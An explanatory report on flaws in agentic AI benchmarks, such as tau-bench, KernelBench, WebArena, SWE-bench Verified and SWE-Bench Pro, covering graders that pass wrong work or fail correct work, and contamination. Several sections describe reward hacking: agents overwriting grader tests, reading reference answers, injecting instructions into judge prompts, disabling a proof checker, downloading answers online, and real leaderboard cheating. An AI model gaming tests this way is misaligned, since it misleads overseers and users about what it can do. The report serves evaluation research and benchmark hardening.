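# Flaws in agentic AI evaluations, and whether AI companies market models on them

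## What is an agentic evaluation, and what does its score claim?

An agentic evaluation is a test in which an AI system has to carry out a task rather than answer a question. The system, called an agent, is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. It might fix a bug in a program, change a customer's flight or find a fact on the web. When the agent stops, a program, a person or another model checks whether it succeeded. Researchers share and reuse sets of these tasks, called benchmarks, and an agent's score is usually the fraction of tasks it completes.

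In 2025 and 2026, researchers who checked widely used agentic benchmarks reported that many of them accept incorrect work, reject correct work, or measure something other than the model. Some critics add that AI companies still use the results to advertise their models. Understanding how these tests work helps in judging both claims.

### One task from start to finish

*τ-bench* ("tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for an invented shop and an invented airline. A second language model plays the customer. In one airline task it plays Mia Li, following an instruction that the agent never sees. Li wants a one-way economy ticket from New York to Seattle on May 20, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m., preferably direct, and the cheapest if several options fit. Li has three bags, wants no insurance and hopes to pay with two travel certificates. If the airline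 accepts only one, Li would rather use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card.

An agent's environment is the files, databases and software it works in. In this evaluation, the environment is a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can access the database only through 13 tools, six of which change it, and has a policy document with the airline's rules. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and the policy, passes messages back and forth, and stops the agent after 30 actions.

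Yao and colleagues print the full record of one attempt, or trial, by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent asked for a user ID and the trip details, looked up Li's profile and searched for direct flights. It found two, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., but Li turned both down. It then found two evening itineraries with one stop in Atlanta, at $255 and $261, and Li chose the cheaper one. Li asked to pay with both certificates. The policy allows only one per booking, so the agent proposed using the $250 certificate and charging $5 to the card, then waited for Li to agree. As a gold member, Li gets three free bags in economy. The booking tool does not check this, so the agent had to enter the correct number of paid bags. The agent made the reservation with one call to that tool, and the conversation ended.

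The grader checks almost none of this. It compares the final database with the one that the benchmark's reference solution produces, and the trial passes only if the two are identical. If the customer also asked for information, such as the size of a refund, the grader searches the agent's messages for the right figure. There is no partial credit. An agent also gets no credit for saying that it has booked the flight. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes that statement from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

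GPT-4o failed a similar task in the shop. The customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order, and the shop's rules allow one exchange per order, so the agent needed to collect both items before making the exchange. It exchanged only the keyboard, and the tool then rejected the thermostat exchange. The conversation was polite and mostly competent, but the trial rightly failed because the database was wrong.

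GPT-4o scored an average of 61.2% on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. These averages don't show how consistently the agent solves the same task. The agent's chance of solving a given shop task eight times out of eight was under 25%.

### Where errors can enter

A multiple-choice test needs a much simpler setup than an agentic evaluation. Each question is a fixed piece of text with only a few possible answers. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes a common way of scoring MMLU, a large exam of academic and professional knowledge, in which software reads the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter. The software can then check the most likely letter against an answer key. Such tests can still mislead, for instance by favouring models that happen to suit the format.

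*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the extra difficulty of evaluating agents to the setup and the result. Besides wording the task, benchmark developers have to build an environment and a set of tools, and a fault in either can make a task impossible or let an agent pass without solving it. Agents then produce code, edited files and free text, each of which may have many correct versions, so the grader has to accept all of those and reject everything else.

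A capable agent can fail a task because the instructions leave out a small detail. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. El Filali and Bedar say this kind of task measures guesswork.

Careful authors also miss errors. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer instruction, ran an agent on it, read the record and rewrote the instruction until they were sure that no ambiguity remained. When they later read 40 trials that GPT-4o had failed in the shop, they found that typos or ambiguities in the instructions had caused four of the failures, and they fixed them. Nobody could have seen from the score that these failures were due to the benchmark.

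### From an ability to an advertised score

Zhu and colleagues treat a sound evaluation as a chain of two equivalences:

the agent has the ability ⇔ the agent succeeds at the task ⇔ the grader reports success

A task has task validity if an agent can solve it if, and only if, the agent has the ability the task is supposed to test. A shortcut violates this condition by letting an agent pass without the ability. For example, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. The condition also fails when a task is impossible or badly specified, because an agent that has the ability may still be unable to solve it.

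The right-hand equivalence, outcome validity, means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. Without it, a grader can produce false passes, accepting trials in which the agent did not do the task, or false fails, rejecting trials in which the agent did. Trials on tasks that no agent could fairly do also count as false fails. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their grader allows false passes. For example, an agent might violate the policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit consent, and still leave the database in the correct state.

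Anthropic reports an opposite case on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench in which the simulated customer can also use tools (Barres and Dong, 2025, *τ²-Bench*). Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the reference solution did, but the grader marked the trial as a failure. That was a false fail if the task was meant to test how well the model serves the customer, but it may have been correct if the task was meant to test whether the model enforces the spirit of the airline's policy.

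Even a benchmark with perfect tasks and a perfect grader only shows that an agent can do those tasks. People usually want to conclude something broader, such as that the agent is good at customer service or software engineering. That conclusion requires construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing the benchmark sets out to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. Unlike the two equivalences, construct validity is a matter of degree, and it depends on the claim. The same τ-bench score might be good evidence about routine flight changes but poor evidence about calming an angry passenger. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) therefore has evaluators state their claim before they begin to validate it.

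Yao and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on construct validity, although they did not present it that way. Their benchmark, τ-bench, is meant to measure, among other things, whether agents follow a company's rules. When they removed the policy document and reran the tasks with GPT-4o, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense. Most of the retail score therefore came from something other than reading and applying the policy, so quoting it as a measure of rule-following would be an overstatement, even if the grading were accurate.

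Benchmark papers often give no evidence that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, agentic and otherwise, and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of this, known as construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The arithmetic of misgrading

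How much do false passes and false fails change a score? Let s be the agent's true success rate, a the share of its failures that the grader wrongly passes, and b the share of its successes that the grader wrongly fails. The reported score is then

reported score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

The first term counts the real successes that the grader passes, and the second counts the failures that it passes by mistake. (If no agent could fairly do a task, s has to stand for how the agent would have done on a fair version.) The algebra applies to any grader, human or machine. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation for language models that grade other models' answers, and takes its correction for grading errors from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests.

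Take a weak agent that truly succeeds 40% of the time and a strong one that succeeds 60% of the time.

| The grader's errors | Weak agent's reported score | Strong agent's reported score | Strong agent's reported lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| a = 10%, b = 10% for both agents | 42% | 58% | 16 points |
| Weak: a = 20%, b = 0%; strong: a = 10%, b = 20% | 52% | 52% | 0 points |
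| Weak: a = 30%, b = 0%; strong: a = 10%, b = 20% | 58% | 52% | −6 points |

When the error rates are the same for both agents, their ranking stays the same as long as a and b add up to less than one. The gap between their scores is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which here shrinks it from 20 points to 16. True scores below a/(a + b) come out too high, and those above it come out too low. In Lee and colleagues' example, a is 30% and b is 10%, so that threshold is 75%.

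The bottom two rows are more worrying because the grader treats the agents differently. A real lead of 20 points disappears in the first of these rows and becomes a deficit in the second. This could plausibly happen, since a weak agent may pass some tasks by leaving the environment untouched, while a strong one may fail others by finding correct solutions that the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate.

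*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal between two real models on a non-agentic test. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the exam MMLU-Pro, and two larger models each graded the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind with one grader and 11.5 points behind with the other. Both graders were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. The quantity 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Correcting the scores with a single set of error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. The result shows that a reversal can happen with real models and a common grading method, but it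 can't be used to estimate how often agentic rankings reverse, because graders that run tests or compare databases make different mistakes.

Nobody can work out the error rates a and b from the reported score alone. To estimate them, someone has to check a sample of trials, separately for each agent if the rates might differ between agents.

### The claim under examination

The charge against agentic evaluations combines three assertions:

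1. Agentic evaluations are often invalid, in that their tasks or graders break the chain from ability to grade, or their scores do not support the broader conclusions that people draw from them.
2. This is true of many prominent benchmarks, including ones that leading AI companies use.
3. AI companies market their models on these evaluations.

Daniel Kang's talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (November 2025) clearly states the first two. Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and a co-author of Zhu and colleagues' paper, argued that complex environments and outputs leave a lot of room for bugs, and that almost every agentic benchmark in wide use at the frontier AI labs has issues. "Issues" could mean anything from a typo in one task to a fault that lets an agent score 100% without solving any tasks, so testing the assertion about prominent benchmarks means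 asking how large the errors are as well as how many benchmarks have them.

Buntz (2026) writes in a trade press article, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, that companies cite benchmark numbers in press releases and that investors use them to justify valuations. Evidence for this has to come from what companies publish when they launch a model, not from audits of graders. Companies could be advertising scores from sound benchmarks. They could also be advertising scores from unsound ones without knowing it, which would be a different failing from doing so after seeing an audit.

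## How can an agent pass a test without doing the task?

An agent can pass a test without doing the task if it can produce the evidence that the grader checks for, such as a changed database, a program or a written answer. Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist to ten agentic benchmarks and ran experiments on the faults they found. Four of the benchmarks allow such false passes, in different ways.

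### When the right answer is to change nothing

Some of τ-bench's simulated customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, checks the policy and refuses. The database should end up unchanged, and these tasks don't require any particular text in the reply. An agent that never answers the customer therefore gets the same grade as one that refuses for the right reason.

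Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, because the requests in the tasks it passes are impossible. On the airline tasks, it beats the GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%. Its results never vary, so it still scores 38% when a task counts only if the agent passes it in all of several trials.

A smaller group of tasks (2% of airline, 3.6% of shop) requires a short piece of information, which the grader searches for anywhere in the agent's messages. An agent that prints the whole database passes these too, which raises the scores for an agent with no ability to 40% on airline and 9.6% on shop.

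Impossible requests are worth including, since a company would not want an agent that grants forbidden refunds. The flaw is that τ-bench treats an unchanged database as enough evidence of a proper refusal. An agent that can't do anything can therefore score 38%. This doesn't mean that τ-bench overstated GPT-4o's score by 38 points, because GPT-4o may have earned some of its passes on the impossible requests by refusing correctly. But readers need to know the trivial agent's score to make sense of a 35%, and of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, came with one.

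### Tests that try too few inputs

In KernelBench, agents write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models on graphics processors. The agent receives a working version written with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and must write a faster one that gives the same results. The grader runs both versions on random numbers and compares the outputs.

The input numbers changed from test to test, but the size of the arrays and their layout in memory did not. A kernel could therefore pass even if it worked only for that size and layout. Zhu and colleagues show one such kernel. It has no safeguard for when the processor runs more parallel threads than there are numbers to process, so it then reads memory that was never filled.

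For some tasks, even varying the input numbers barely changed the correct output. One task is to compute the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. That mean is 1/n whatever the input, so a kernel that ignored its input could still match the reference.

To see how much this mattered, Zhu and colleagues tested kernels produced by the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI had presented in 2025 as an agent that discovers and optimises kernels automatically. They sampled three kernels for each task in KernelBench's first level and had OpenAI's model o3-mini look for possible faults and write a test for each fault. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all of Sakana's kernels. They found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

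That also undermines claims about speed, since a fast kernel is of little use if its results are wrong. Sakana's researchers had themselves reported another weakness. KernelBench ran the reference solution first and left its results in the processor's memory, where the kernel under test could read them.

The KernelBench figure is stronger evidence of inflated results than the τ-bench figure because it comes from a published system's output rather than from an agent built to expose the flaw. But it covers only one system, and another agent's kernels might contain more or fewer hidden errors.

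### Loose matching of answers

WebArena tests whether agents can use websites to find information or make changes. For some questions, the grader checks only that the expected text appears somewhere in the reply, so an agent can surround the right answer with irrelevant or wrong ones and still pass. For others, a language model judges the reply, and it accepts an empty one when the right answer is "N/A". An agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the benchmark.

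The judge also accepts some plainly wrong answers. In one task, the agent has to work out how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the judge passed it.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults overstate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. An error of that size could change the ranking of two agents with similar scores, but it wouldn't make a poor agent look like a good one.

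### Tests within the agent's reach

SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, gives agents freelance software jobs. It grades their work with tests that simulate everything a user would do with the finished feature, partly to make the grading harder to game. But the tests were stored in a password-protected archive on a file system that agents could write to. The password kept agents from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

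SWE-Lancer's flaw is different from a test that misses some errors. The agent could control which tests ran, so even good tests couldn't stop it from passing without doing the task. KernelBench's tests still measured something, and adding more inputs would improve them. Zhu and colleagues show that an agent could get a perfect score on SWE-Lancer this way, but they don't report that any model did.

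### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for such openings systematically. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed reported cases of reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. They sorted the underlying design flaws into eight classes:

| Class of flaw | What the design allows | Example |
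|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share a machine or a process | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same container as the agent's changes |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions | NetArena's public repository holds 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution | The grader may run the agent's answer as a program | AgentBench's database tasks |
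| Prompt injection | An answer can carry instructions to the model that judges it | WebArena doesn't mark off the answer from the rest of the judge's prompt |
| Weak string matching | A reply passes because it contains the expected text somewhere | WebArena's short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks an easier property than the intended one | MLE-bench doesn't treat a crash in its scoring code as a failure |
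| Trusting untrusted output | The grader takes results from a place the agent can alter | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file in such a place |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs | AgentBench's database container runs with full administrator rights |

Wang and colleagues then built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent (Claude Code, in their experiments) to audit a benchmark. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark works and where a tested agent's output enters the grader. It then searches the code for the eight classes of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point and revises it to raise the score. The exploit may use only information that a model could see and actions it could take during a normal evaluation.

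The audit covered ten benchmarks:

- **Software:** SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE and SkillsBench
- **Command line:** Terminal-Bench
- **Machine-learning engineering:** MLE-bench
- **Desktop and web use:** OSWorld and WebArena
- **Network management:** NetArena
- **Mixed tasks:** AgentBench

BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. It scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, because the tasks there are so varied, although it could pass all the database tasks.

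BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws, but that total is a poor measure of how bad the problem is. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that each affect one. The most common causes of the near-perfect scores were isolation failures and graders that relied on output the agent could alter. Neither requires an exploit tailored to each task.

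The group had published similar results in April 2026. Buntz reported on an audit of eight benchmarks in which the exploits scored 100% or close to it on six, roughly 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*, a post from the same group, covers 13 benchmarks and 45 working exploits. In one example, a Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to use the C language to write a fast extension to a Python program. The tests check that the compiled extension exists and that the Python program is accurate and fast enough, but they never run the C code. An agent could pass with an extension that does nothing, as long as it made the Python program fast by other means.

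Zhu and colleagues found no vulnerabilities in the implementation of SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench or OSWorld, but BenchJack got near-perfect scores on all three the following year. For SWE-bench Verified, the results probably differ because the two teams looked for different things. Zhu and colleagues noted that agents couldn't reach the reference solutions, while Wang and colleagues found that an agent's changes could affect the reported test results.

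BenchJack's scores may also be too high as a measure of what a model could do. Part of the WebArena exploit replaces the model with a stand-in program that answers for both the agent and the judge. A model taking the test wouldn't normally control its own judge, so this seems to go beyond the audit's rules.

### Does a weak benchmark mean inflated scores?

Wang and colleagues designed BenchJack to get the highest score it could without doing the tasks. It showed that an agent can push *a*, the share of its failures that the grader wrongly passes, close to 100% on these benchmarks. For an agent that is honestly trying to do the tasks, *a* could be close to zero. The audit is therefore evidence that the benchmarks' security is weak, but it does not measure how often agents cheated in published evaluations, so it does not by itself show that those results are inflated.

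*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that was present in two trials of the same task but used in only one. In the task, from Terminal-Bench 3, agents must work out which records in a telecom dataset belong to the same customer, and the correct groupings were available online. In one trial, the agent built a program that grouped the records it had been given. In the other, the agent downloaded the answers and converted them into the required format. Both trials passed with the same reward.

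An agent's attempt to exploit a flaw may not change its score. Zheng and colleagues had people examine 456 trials in detail, and some of the exploits they found relied on features of the environment that had no effect on the grader. Of these trials, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking. That percentage doesn't show how common reward hacking is in the runs behind published scores, because the researchers selected the trials from a much larger collection and included some in which the agent had been prompted to cheat.

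Evaluators may need more than a transcript to tell whether an agent has used a flaw. Zheng and colleagues' system also records what happens on the machine running the evaluation, including which files reach the grader and where the final score comes from. It reached a verdict in about seven of every eight trials, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. A language model given only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time.

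An audit can also miss flaws in a benchmark. When Zheng and colleagues ran BenchJack's scan on tasks from Terminal-Bench 3, it identified the full sequence of weaknesses behind only 23% of the exploits that people had confirmed. They were comparing BenchJack with their own tool and had switched off its exploit-writing stage, so the result may understate what BenchJack can find.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports multiple instances of cheating and reward hacking on the public leaderboard for version 2.0. Most often, agents had found solutions on the internet. This is direct evidence that models sometimes exploit tests in real evaluations. It supports the claim that the affected entries' scores were inflated, but it doesn't show that every score on the leaderboard was, let alone scores on the other nine benchmarks in the audit.

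### What the maintainers have fixed

Zhu and colleagues caution that their findings apply only to the benchmark versions they checked. Terminal-Bench, for example, has changed a lot in a short time. Its maintainers responded to the leaderboard cases by requiring a full record of every passing trial and scoring any trial with reward hacking as zero. They also take down submissions that involve cheating and decide case by case whether the organisation may submit again.

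In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, mostly for problems other than weak security. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, some tasks depended on outside software that had since changed, some gave agents too little time or computing power, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. Most of the agents the maintainers compared scored higher afterwards, with a largest gain of 12.1%. Agents had therefore been failing tasks in the old version that they deserved to pass, while its weak security also left it open to false passes.

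Fixing the isolation problem required a design change, so Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the agent and the grader in separate containers and passes only the agent's finished files between them. Zheng and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is a good fix. They sorted weaknesses into seven categories, including access to hidden answers and control over the grader's files. In four of the categories, a separate environment for the grader would have blocked the exploits in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks.

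Running the grader in a separate container did not fix graders that treat an error as a pass, or tests that accept something other than the intended work. The telecom answers came from the internet, so separate containers made no difference. In another Terminal-Bench 3 task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which software checks each step. The agent submitted a file that turned off the central check, and the isolated grader passed the invalid proof.

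Terminal-Bench 3.0 still gives agents open internet access, because the maintainers want to test them with their full set of tools. The maintainers instruct agents not to look for solutions, and describe this instruction as "surprisingly effective". For version 4.0, they fixed another 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because solutions had become public. They also changed the version numbering to show when a fix affects only the grader, as fixes that close loopholes often do. After such a fix, evaluators can regrade the agents' saved work without rerunning the trials.

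## Why did OpenAI withdraw its support for two coding benchmarks?

Graders can also reject correct work. OpenAI found this problem was widespread when it audited two popular coding benchmarks in 2026. In February it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create, and recommended that AI developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that recommendation. Much of the problem comes from how both benchmarks turn old code changes into tests.

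### How a bug report becomes a task

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Each task is built from an issue (a post that reports a bug or requests a feature) and the pull request that resolved it (a code change that a programmer proposed and the project accepted). The pull request contains both the fix and tests for it.

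The agent gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to solve the issue. It can't see the tests that grade its edit. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of these tests. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has solved the issue. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else. The edit has to pass every test in both groups.

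This method yielded 2,294 realistic tasks without anyone writing new tests. But programmers write such tests to confirm one particular fix, often after a discussion that the agent can't read. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn asked why a function ignored its `copy` setting. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, so the test checks for a warning, in their exact words, that the setting is unused and will disappear in version 0.24. An agent would fail if it made the setting work, or if it phased the setting out but worded the warning differently.

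To find and remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its issue was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question, or reported another major problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. From these, OpenAI selected 500 for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take a programmer more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

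GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose on tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI warned even then that some of the tasks were probably in models' training data, since the projects are public.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

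By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

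In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In another 18.8%, they tested features missing from the issue description. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a strict test can reject working code. Pylint can draw diagrams of a program's structure, and a user asked for these to include type hints, the notes in Python code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who made the change wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name. The user's request doesn't mention the name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with a different name, the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams.

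In one example, from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests check a feature that the task description doesn't mention. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If a is divisible by p, x = 0 is always a solution, and a user reported that the function left it out. An agent can fix that by adding the missing case. But the original pull request also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the agent is shown only the one about zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other issues.

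The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum, because the engineers didn't review the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The other 418 tasks, which aren't known to be flawed, make up 83.6% of the benchmark, only slightly more than the best score at the time.

If the top agent failed all 82 flawed tasks, it solved about 97% of the rest, and real progress could have added less than three points to its score. If it passed some of the 82, it had more room to improve, but part of its score came from tasks that a good programmer could hardly pass.

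### Signs that models remembered the answers

OpenAI had identified 31 tasks as almost impossible, yet its own model GPT-5.2 solved them. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning correctly included the detail that a setting with that name had appeared in Django around version 4.1 or 4.2. This detail came from the project's later history, so a programmer working from the issue would not have known it.

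Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score over the previous half-year. OpenAI shows evidence of memory for only one of them, but if memory explains most of the others, contamination could have produced a gain as large as that entire rise.

Contamination does the most damage when the tests are also unfair. If the tests require a name that the issue leaves out, remembering that name may be an agent's only reliable way to pass, whereas on a fair task, remembering the fix saves the agent some work.

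To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's description, reference solution and tests, and up to 15 turns to find out what the other model remembered. It could change its questions, the other model's general instructions and the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself, and OpenAI's researchers read the examples they published.

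Every model recalled something, but the published examples vary in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task's identifier. It came close to the wording of the issue, which concerned usernames in Django, and reproduced the exact change to the pattern that checks them. This is hard to explain without exposure to the task or the fix.
- **GPT-5.2** received part of an issue's title, which said that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. Most of the fix follows from that. The model also gave the original fix's check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.
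- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix had deleted those lines, so they were already in the code that an agent receives with the task. Recalling them shows that the model had seen Astropy's code, but not necessarily the fix.

OpenAI published examples of contamination but no count of the contaminated tasks. The probe is therefore good evidence that models had seen some of the benchmark's material, but it can't show how much this raised their scores.

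### How many correct solutions did the tests reject?

OpenAI made both the benchmark and some of the models it tested, and its engineers looked only at tasks that one model had trouble solving. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, independently checked all 500 tasks. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each issue and its tests and decide whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. A task counted as too strict only if both models flagged it. Among tasks that earlier evidence had classified as too strict or fair, this method flagged 89% of the strict ones and 4% of the fair ones.

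The models flagged 117 tasks, or 23% of the benchmark. In one, part of Django crashed when someone submitted a date with an enormous year. To resolve the issue as written, a fix only has to stop the crash, but the test also requires it to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

Aggarwal and Hu also reran tests, because a judge's opinion doesn't prove that agents lost credit for working code. They collected 2,186 failed solutions to the flagged tasks from the 30 highest-scoring public entries, choosing solutions that had failed only the tests for the issue itself. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen any test requirements that the issue didn't state, and 61% of the solutions passed the looser tests.

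Loosening any test will let more solutions through, including wrong ones. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions then passed. The difference supports the judges' flags. If every newly passing solution to a flagged task were correct, each of the 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. That is an upper limit, because the looser tests probably accept some wrong solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 both judged the tests and rewrote them, so the two steps aren't independent.

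A score of 80.9% could be too high because the model had memorized answers or too low because the tests were too strict, and nobody can tell which without measuring both effects.

### The recommended replacement

Scale AI, which also provides evaluation services to AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro from 1,865 tasks in 41 software projects (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). The tasks are larger than those in Verified, with reference solutions that average 107 lines of code across four files. Scale AI published 731 of the tasks and kept the others private.

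They tried to prevent contamination by choosing public projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share that software on the same terms. They expected this requirement to discourage companies from training on the code. They also bought private code from startups for 276 of the unpublished tasks.

To make the tests fairer, people rewrote each problem's description and added a list of requirements. Where necessary, they also listed the functions and classes that the tests checked for. In the pylint task, the agent would have learned from such a list that it had to name its function `get_annotation`.

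GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that reject valid solutions when agents have less guidance. Some of it may arise because a detailed list of requirements makes the tasks easier. The list is also a new source of error, because a correct solution can still fail if the list omits or misstates something the tests check.

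When OpenAI ran its contamination probe on Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI acknowledged that Pro wasn't perfect but recommended it to other developers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, similarly switched its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, as it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

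### Two early warnings

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a critic who had used Claude to review 100 random Pro tasks urged developers not to adopt the benchmark, calling it much worse than Verified. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests still supplied an email address, so an agent could pass without making the address optional. The critic suspected that Scale AI had collected any code change that touched a test, even trivially.

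The review also found lists of requirements that described the reference solution in far more detail than the tests called for. In one task, the tests required a wrong answer. The programmers of a tool called flipt had accidentally made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later fixed this, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so an agent that implemented the condition correctly would fail.

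In May, the startup Datacurve measured both kinds of grading error. It ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen Pro tasks, for 900 trials. A language model then judged whether each solution worked, and its verdict differed from that of Pro's grader on about 32% of the trials. VentureBeat reports that the grader accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

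The 8.5% and 24% must be shares of all trials, because they add up to 32.5%, which is close to the overall error rate of 32%. The wording suggests instead that 8.5% of the wrong solutions passed and 24% of the correct ones failed, which would make the figures the error rates *a* and *b* in the formula for misgrading. But the overall error rate would then lie between 8.5% and 24%, depending on how many solutions were correct, and could not reach 32%.

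The error rates *a* and *b* are therefore higher than those figures. For example, if half of the solutions were correct, the grader rejected 48% of the correct ones and accepted 17% of the wrong ones. With those error rates, a true gap of 20 points between two agents would be measured as only 7 points. The grader's average score was 15.5 points lower than the judge's, whatever the share of correct solutions, because it wrongly failed many more trials than it wrongly passed.

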